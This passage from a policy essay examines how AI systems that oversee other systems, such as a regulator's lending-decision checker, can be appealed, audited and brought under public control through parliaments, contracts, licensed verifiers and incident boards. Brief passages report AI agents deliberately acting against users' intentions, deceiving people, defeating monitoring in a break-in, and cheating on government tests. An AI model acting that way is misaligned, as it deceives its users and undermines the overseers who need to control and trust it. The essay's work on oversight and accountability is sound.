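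The DSA record covers companies judging what people post, not a public body judging AI systems, so its appeal rates are a poor guide to how often a bank would contest a flag. Its lessons about missing evidence and ignored rulings apply more readily, since a regulator could also withhold a file or decline to follow a recommendation.

### When appeals put pressure on an overseer

Whether a wronged party appeals depends on notice and cost. If an action costs a bank *L*, the chance of winning is *w* and the appeal costs *k*, appealing is worthwhile only if

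*wL* > *k*.

Suppose the regulator fines a bank 500 for each flagged decision. An appeal with an 80% chance of winning is worth 400, so a bank whose lawyers cost 450 per case will pay the fine instead. The regulator could collect nearly 25 million a month in fines for false alarms without any appeals. Letting a bank contest many similar flags together would solve this, as class actions partly did in Michigan.

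Free appeals create a different problem, because someone else has to pay for them. Under the DSA, platforms pay the outside dispute bodies regardless of who wins. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (2026) that the fees now reward the number of cases over the quality of decisions. A regulator could avoid this incentive by giving its tribunal a fixed budget. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, found the system operational but identified problems with fees, how platforms tell users about the system, and whether platforms implement decisions.

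The penalty should normally wait until the appeal is over. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, and a family that loses its wages for that long may never fully recover. Suspending the penalty also gives the regulator a reason to settle appeals quickly. But a bank could appeal just to gain time. A tribunal could allow immediate action where delay would harm applicants, for example by ordering a bank to stop using a lending model while it contests the fine.

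Tribunals should publish their rulings, and the regulator should publish its concessions. Otherwise the regulator can concede each case before anyone else learns of the fault, as the Australian government did. Under the DSA, User Rights publishes anonymised decisions with reasons, which platforms can use to find weaknesses in their systems.

Even with publication, each wronged party still has to appeal. A *duty to correct like cases* would require a regulator that loses or concedes an appeal to identify and reconsider its other findings that rest on the same error. Suppose 40 of the 800 successful appeals arose because the overseer counts one-off bonuses as salary. If banks contest these flags at the usual rate, about 2,500 false alarms have that cause. The duty would correct all of them, instead of only the 40 that were successfully appealed.

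Correcting the same error across other files is easier with software than with human inspectors. The regulator can fix the fault, rerun the month's files and withdraw any flags that no longer appear. The rerun may also reveal unlawful refusals that the system missed, because misreading income can make such a refusal look reasonable. If nobody can identify the cause of an error, staff could instead read a sample of similar files and reconsider the whole group if many are wrong.

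If a ruling applied to every similar case, one mistaken ruling could undo thousands of correct findings. The regulator should therefore have to either appeal to a higher court by a deadline or apply the ruling to all similar cases. It might fight each appeal harder because more would depend on the outcome, but that would at least bring the dispute into the open.

Finally, somebody has to review the actions that nobody appealed. In the lending example, a random sample of 300 such actions would contain about 295 errors. The better overseer imagined earlier had the same appeal record, but a sample of its unappealed actions would contain none. Neither sample would reveal cases where the overseer should have acted but didn't.

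Random reviews do not automatically improve decisions. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5–10% of its draft opinions for quality review. The review did not appreciably change how often a higher court later sent cases back. A regulator should therefore use random review mainly to measure errors, and should assign it to someone outside the team that made the findings.

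### AI that helps people appeal

AI can make appeals worthwhile by reducing their cost. If a drafting tool cut a bank's cost per appeal from 450 to 50, it would make sense to contest a fine of 500. If banks appealed 20% of false alarms instead of 2%, and succeeded at the same rate, about 8,000 would be corrected each month instead of 800. But the regulator would have to decide 9,990 appeals a month, which would take about 42 full-time staff at half an hour per appeal.

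AI also makes weak appeals easier to file. Platforms already penalise people who misuse the complaint system. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions, by Maynard's count, for manifestly unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025. A regulator that did the same could deter people with good cases, particularly those who could not tell how strong their case was.

The greater benefit might be in finding misses. A consumer group could ask rejected applicants to share their files and use its own AI to pick out refusals that look unlawful. If 300,000 applicants a month were refused and 10% of them shared their files, the group would receive about 20 of the 200 misses. Its staff could check the most suspicious files and take the strongest cases to the regulator, much as digiQ does with posts. Applicants would have to trust the group with their financial records, and those who did might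 not be typical.

### AI that decides appeals

A regulator with 9,990 appeals would be tempted to let software decide them. That software would need a checker too, so the regress of overseers would resume.

Correlated errors are the more immediate problem. Suppose the AI judge has the same 5% false-alarm rate as the overseer. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly uphold only 5% of the false alarms that reached it. If the correlation between their errors is *r* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, it will wrongly uphold a share

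*f* + *r*(1 − *f*).

With *r* at 0.5, 52.5% of the original 999 appeals would fail. Banks would win about 475, compared with about 949 before an independent judge. The lower success rate would look like evidence that the overseer had become more accurate. In the worst case, where both systems share a blind spot completely, nobody would win an appeal about it and the appeals record would show no errors.

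The DSA bars platforms from deciding internal complaints solely by automated means and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. TikTok handled about 84,000 complaints a day in the second half of 2025, so the requirement's effect depends heavily on whether that supervision is more than nominal.

A safer division of work would let the AI judge grant appeals but leave every rejection to a person. In the example, the AI judge would grant about 475 of the 999 appeals, and people would decide the other 524 in about 262 hours. But banks could also contest the 800 correct flags, and at the same correlation the AI judge would wrongly withdraw about 80 of them. The applicants would not know, and the banks would have no reason to object. The regulator would therefore also need people to review a sample of the appeals the AI judge granted.

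## Proposals for public control of automated oversight

A tribunal can make the regulator withdraw a flag, but it does not decide how many unlawful refusals a country should tolerate, or whether software should read the files at all. *Public control* of an AI overseer means that citizens, or people whom citizens can vote out, have the power to:

1. set the standards it applies and the threshold at which it flags a decision,
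2. see how well it performs,
3. change or stop it, and
4. remove the people responsible for it.

Each power is weak without the others. A parliament that sets a maximum miss rate of 10% but sees only the vendor's figures may never learn that the real rate is 20%. Even if it finds out, it can only complain unless it can change the overseer or remove someone.

The main proposals supply different powers:

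| Proposal | Set | See | Change or stop | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister answers to a parliament with technical staff | Yes | Yes, if the staff can run tests | Yes, through the minister | Yes |
| State owns the overseer | Yes | Only what officials disclose | Yes | No new power |
| Contract with audit and exit rights | When the state signs or renews | Yes, through the auditor | Yes, if a replacement is ready | The vendor only |
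| Licensed private verifiers | Partly | Mostly officials | Yes, through officials | The verifier only |
| Incident investigators | No | In depth, after a failure | Recommendations only | No |
| Independent board | No | Partly | Single decisions | No |
| Citizens' panel | Recommendations only | Only what officials show it | No | No |

### Ministers and parliamentary staff

The attraction of making a minister answer for the overseer is that Parliament can question one person without first working out whether the vendor, the operators or the agency head was at fault, and voters can remove that person's government.

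A minister knows little about how software handles a million loan files. If parliament forces a minister out over a faulty update, the replacement will know no more. Giving ministers authority over the overseer also lets them protect their friends.

A legislature can reduce both problems by separating the general standard from individual verdicts. The minister would propose a maximum miss rate for parliament to approve, and the regulator would choose a threshold that met that standard. Any instruction from the minister about the overseer would have to be in writing and reach parliament the same day. The minister would then answer for the standard, and the agency head for meeting it.

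Parliament would still need people who understand the evidence. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, when it stopped funding the office, and the UK Parliament has a small office that writes briefings on science. Overseeing an AI overseer also takes staff who can test software. They could check the audit office's work without repeating it. If the audit office plants 250 unlawful decisions to test the overseer, one parliamentary researcher could read them all in about 125 hours and judge whether they resemble real cases. The researcher could also add 50 invented cases. If the overseer caught 80% of the audit office's cases but only half of parliament's, the gap would be too large to attribute to chance, and the committee could ask what caused it.

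Members of the governing party may prefer not to order a known-answer test of an AI overseer. Germany's constitution deals with a similar problem by letting a quarter of the members of the Bundestag force an inquiry. A parliament could likewise let a minority of its members order the test.

### Diella, Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a software avatar with an actor's face and voice, as a minister in his cabinet and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Diella's promised task is to help judge companies' bids for state contracts, not other AI systems, so it does not fit the definition of an AI overseer. But it shows what happens to accountability when a government puts software in a public office.

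So far Diella seems to have done much less than its title suggests. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's online portal. Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that in February it was technically still a chatbot, and quoted an IT expert who knew of no public evidence that it could make decisions on its own. Rama has said it will eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders. The government says Diella's decisions will be auditable, but as of August it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

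Formally, Prime Minister Rama answers for Diella. The presidential decree that appointed him also gave him direct responsibility for it, the Tirana Times reported. The newspaper also reported that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which developed and runs Diella, is under his authority. The actor Anila Bisha sued Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, and a private company that helped produce the avatar, claiming that the government had used her face and voice without permission. The government rejects her claim.

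In December 2025 a special court placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect them of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders, the Tirana Times reported. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged both, and authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets linked to the alleged scheme. There were no indictments at that point, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

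The allegations remain unproven, but they expose a weakness in Rama's promise, which is that the people who choose the software's data and settings can still take bribes. If Diella starts to evaluate tenders, whether the results are honest will depend on whoever runs AKSHI.

Diella still had its title in November 2026, when it presented a new centralised procurement system in a video message, according to 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Kosova.Today's *Rama luan kartën e inteligjencës artificiale* (2026) reported that Rama presented the platform as a revolution in procurement. It is unclear when AI will do any of the work. In October the economy minister said AI would start being used in procurement that autumn, according to Abc News, but an undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency gives the goal as autumn of the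 following year.

Albanians therefore know whom to hold responsible, and parliament or voters can remove him. Judging him is harder because the government has not fully set out what Diella should do or how outsiders will check that it does so.

### Public ownership and better contracts

If the state owned the overseer, the regulator could keep every version, let auditors rerun any file, and change the system without a vendor's consent. No company could cite trade secrets to refuse to answer questions. The state could build its own model or run one that anyone can download.

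The usual objection to public ownership is that a public overseer would work less well, because regulators have to compete for engineers with companies that pay far more. If there were 1,000 unlawful loan decisions a month, and the public overseer missed 35% of them while a vendor's missed 20%, public ownership would leave another 150 wronged applicants undetected. Public ownership also does not make officials candid. The Australian government ran Robodebt itself and still disregarded the tribunal's rulings.

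A regulator can get much of the benefit by owning only the parts that embody policy. It could write the instructions, set the threshold, and keep the logs and planted cases on its own computers, while renting the model that reads the files. It could then replace the model without losing the record of how well the old one worked.

The regulator would have to write the remaining controls into its contract for the rented model. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that governments should exercise control before they deploy a system, because a reviewer at the end sees the results but not the trade-offs behind them, and because many harmful results come from systems that work as designed. Santoro wants legislatures and regulators to set basic limits on what a system may optimise, what data it may use, when it may act alone and when it must pause. Vendors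 would have to show how they meet these limits before they win the contract. In the lending example, the regulator could publish a maximum miss rate and have every bidder take the same known-answer test.

This would place political choices at a stage when officials can still change them easily. However, nobody can foresee when the contract is signed how banks will behave three years later. An overseer that passed the bidder's test could fail after the banks changed their lending models, so the contract also needs to require regular tests. Santoro accepts that limits set in advance do not replace later oversight.

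An exit right is also of little use if nothing can replace the overseer. If the regulator uses the higher threshold, its ten approvers can read all 2,400 flags and find nearly 400 unlawful decisions a month. If it switched the overseer off, they could read 2,400 randomly chosen files instead, and would find two or three. The vendor knows this, so it can ignore a threat to cancel.

The regulator can make its threat to cancel the contract credible by paying a second supplier to read 5% of the files every month, with an option to expand. The original vendor should also have to keep its service running for some months after the regulator cancels. These precautions cost money in years when nothing goes wrong, and a minister looking for savings will be tempted to cut them.

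### Licensed private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed *regulatory markets* for AI. The government would specify the results it wanted and license private regulators that could deliver them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators could pay for expertise that a public agency cannot afford, and compete to find better methods. Officials would watch a few licensed regulators, which is easier than watching every AI system themselves.

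Two US legislative texts from 2026 would create something similar for the most powerful AI models. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released one of them as a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Under the draft, the director of CAISI, the government's AI testing body, would have licensed "independent verification organizations" and received their reports. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

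On 23 July they introduced a revised version of these provisions as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It moves licensing from CAISI's director to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

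States have also taken up the idea. California's legislature has passed a bill to set standards for such verifiers, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. In Virginia, an act published on the state's Legislative Information System directed a legislative commission to report by 1 November on a possible licensing scheme.

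Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would need a verifier if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. The process would work like this:

1. The developer retains a licensed verifier and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
2. At least every six months, the verifier reports whether the developer is controlling catastrophic risks adequately. The report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer gets no chance to negotiate over a draft that officials have not seen.
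3. The developer has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has another seven days to judge whether that is enough.
4. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company.

A verifier that used AI to test these models would be running an AI overseer, since the government would be relying on the results. The bill requires licence applicants to describe their technologies and metrics, but it does not set a maximum miss rate. It requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and lets each verifier propose its own way of assessing this. The Under Secretary would have to approve those methods and issue minimum requirements after public consultation. Elected legislators would therefore set a very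 general standard, and officials and private firms would decide most of what it meant in practice.

The most serious objection is that developers would choose their own verifiers. A verifier known to be lenient might attract more clients, as a lenient auditor of company accounts could. The threat of losing its licence should discourage this, but only if officials are likely to notice. Suppose a verifier expects to earn 20 million from its licence over the coming years, and could earn another 5 million by being lenient. The threat works only if being lenient gives it more than a 25% chance of losing the licence. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might operate for years before anything exposed it.

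Under the bill, the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to validate an earlier one, and could do so at random to raise the chance of catching a lenient verifier. Assigning verifiers to developers would go further, because a verifier could not win clients by being lenient, but it would require amending the bill. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, which has spent two years developing the idea, says that the debate has moved on to what verification should look like. Who picks the verifier is probably the most important part of that question.

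The public would see less than officials would. The July bill would make developers publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report, but it exempts the government-held material from freedom of information requests. The Under Secretary, the Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction, but the bill gives journalists and members of the public no right to do so. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence from the AI industry, but it would not have to check whether the verifiers' assessments are correct.

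Courts would also have little role, because a licensed verifier could be liable for a catastrophe only if its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The proposal's supporters could argue that no firm would take on this work if one mistake might bankrupt it. That is plausible, but limiting liability this way leaves loss of the licence as almost the only sanction, so accountability would depend heavily on the Under Secretary. The Secretary of Commerce appoints that official, so voters could influence the choice only through the president.

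### Investigators for AI failures

Accident investigators have a different task from verifiers. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board finds the probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot fine the airline, and people who sue for damages cannot use its report as evidence, so witnesses have less reason to keep quiet.

METR has made a similar proposal for serious incidents caused by AI agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants AI companies to record incidents systematically and wants independent researchers to lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review those investigations in depth. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

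An investigation would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active and whether the agents deceived anyone. It would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether training had rewarded similar behaviour. METR says investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. For a more thorough inquiry, the developer could retrain the model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

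This is far more access than OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. A statutory board could demand that access and ask why the software meant to monitor the agents failed to stop them.

However, 200 refusals are much easier to overlook than a plane crash, so an investigation board for AI overseers would need a different trigger. Suppose the audit office plants 250 unlawful decisions every month. An overseer that misses 20% of them will miss about 50 a month. If the law required an investigation whenever it missed 70 or more in a month, chance alone would trigger one only about once in fifty years, but a rise in the miss rate to 35% would almost always trigger one within a month. A successful lawsuit over refusals that the overseer had passed could also trigger an investigation.

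The board would also lack the power to change anything. US law deals with this by requiring the transportation secretary to respond in writing to the Safety Board's recommendations within 90 days. A similar rule would force the regulator to explain publicly why it rejected a recommendation, and parliament could then decide whether to overrule the regulator. If an incident produced as many records as the Hugging Face one, the board would still depend on its own software, so it should know that software's miss rate before relying on it.

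### Independent boards and citizens' panels

Some people want a body that answers to neither the company nor the government. A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, makes the case for one in the Just Security essay *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. The essay argues that companies drop their own rules when competition makes them inconvenient, while governments use regulation for political ends. It proposes boards, watchdogs, academic laboratories and user councils as a counterweight to both.

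The Oversight Board is the main working example. It has 21 members, and Meta must obey its decisions in individual cases. When Meta took down an anti-scam video from the Taiwanese authorities, for instance, the Board overturned the decision and Meta restored the video. The Board's broader recommendations are not binding, though a committee tracks and publishes what Meta does about them. Meta chose many of the first members, but the Board now recruits its own. Meta still provides all its funding, through a trust. The author says this has not compromised the Board's independence, but recommends an industry-wide fund for future boards.

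The Board has a narrow role when judged by the four powers. It can change single decisions and make some of Meta's conduct public, but it cannot make the company adopt a rule or dismiss an executive. It also works mainly on cases that have already caused harm, which the author considers too slow for AI. Meta plans to rely more on AI to enforce its rules, so a system-wide error could affect many posts before the Board ruled on one of them.

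The essay calls for independent oversight that is "answerable only to the public interest". But accountability in Bovens's sense requires a forum that can question the board and impose consequences. The public interest can do neither, so a board that answers only to it is not accountable. A parliament could solve this by appointing the members for fixed terms, funding the board and requiring it to testify. The board would then resemble an audit office, and a country with a good audit office might not need both.

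A citizens' panel has less authority than a board but a better claim to represent the public, because organisers choose its members by lot. In Ireland, a panel of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country relax its ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum the following year.

The threshold in the lending example suits a panel because it involves a judgment about values that no engineer is especially qualified to make. The audit office could offer three settings, using the error rates from earlier sections:

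| Threshold | Misses a month | False alarms a month | Extra false alarms for each additional violation caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 2,000 | |
| Current | 200 | 49,950 | About 120 |
| Low | 50 | 199,800 | About 1,000 |

The last column compares each setting with the one above it. If the panel thought catching one unlawful refusal was worth up to 250 false alarms, it would choose the current threshold. The panel could make that judgment without knowing how the overseer works, as long as it heard from both applicants and banks and knew how many flags staff had time to read.

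Officials could steer the panel through the options they present. If the regulator offered only the high threshold and the low one, a panel with the same values would choose the high one, since moving to the low threshold adds about 360 false alarms for each additional violation caught. Somebody other than the regulator should therefore write the options, and the panel should be able to ask for more. The panel's conclusion would remain a recommendation, because nobody can vote out people chosen by lot. Parliament should make the final decision and give reasons if it chooses another setting.

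### What the government may keep secret

All of these proposals depend on information that the people running an overseer may want to withhold. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI developers to voluntarily let the government review their most advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot properly judge whether the tests are demanding or whether the government applies them equally to every company.

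The UK's AI Security Institute has been more open, publishing a report on misbehaviour by agents in its own tests. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a tester can discuss its own experiments more freely than a company's unreleased model, and CAISI has also published accounts of agents cheating in its tests. These publications show that government testers can admit to problems in their own work without fully revealing their methods.

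There are good reasons for some secrecy. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them. A detailed report on a security flaw might help someone exploit it. Companies may also stop volunteering their models if the government publishes their trade secrets, which is a particular worry for a scheme that depends on their cooperation.

Even an error rate can be sensitive. Suppose an unlawful refusal saves a bank 12,000 and the penalty is 50,000. If the overseer catches 80% of such refusals, the expected penalty is 40,000, so a bank can expect to lose money by breaking the law. If a faulty update reduces the catch rate to 20%, the expected penalty falls to 10,000 and the bank can expect to profit. Banks would learn this if the regulator published the new figure immediately. But the public most needs to know the figure when the overseer is failing, which is also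 when publishing it would most embarrass the regulator. A fixed delay would be a reasonable compromise. The regulator could have three months to repair the overseer, after which it would have to publish the figure whether or not the repair had worked.

During the delay, a closed parliamentary committee could see the figure. Legislatures already use such committees to oversee intelligence agencies. For an AI overseer, the division might look like this:

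| Information | Public | Closed committee |
|---|---|---|
| Required standard and the officials responsible | Immediately | Immediately |
| Miss and false-alarm rates | Within three months | Immediately |
| Planted cases | After testers stop using them | On request |
| Threshold and detailed instructions | No | On request |
| Serious failures | A summary once the regulator has fixed them | The full record |
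| Companies' trade secrets | No | If needed to judge the overseer |

The government could treat its testing of unreleased models in much the same way. Without revealing any test questions, it could publish the standards it applies, the number of models it has tested and how often it asked for changes. It could give the individual results to a closed committee.

Critics of closed committees point out that members may learn of a serious failure and be unable to tell anyone. The agency can also choose what to show them, and may win their sympathy through long private contact. Parliament can limit these dangers by letting the committee's own technical staff choose which records to examine, and by replacing committee members regularly. The committee should also have the right to publish, without the government's approval, one sentence saying whether the overseer met parliament's standard. Voters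 would then know whether to demand an explanation from the minister, without the threshold being revealed to banks.
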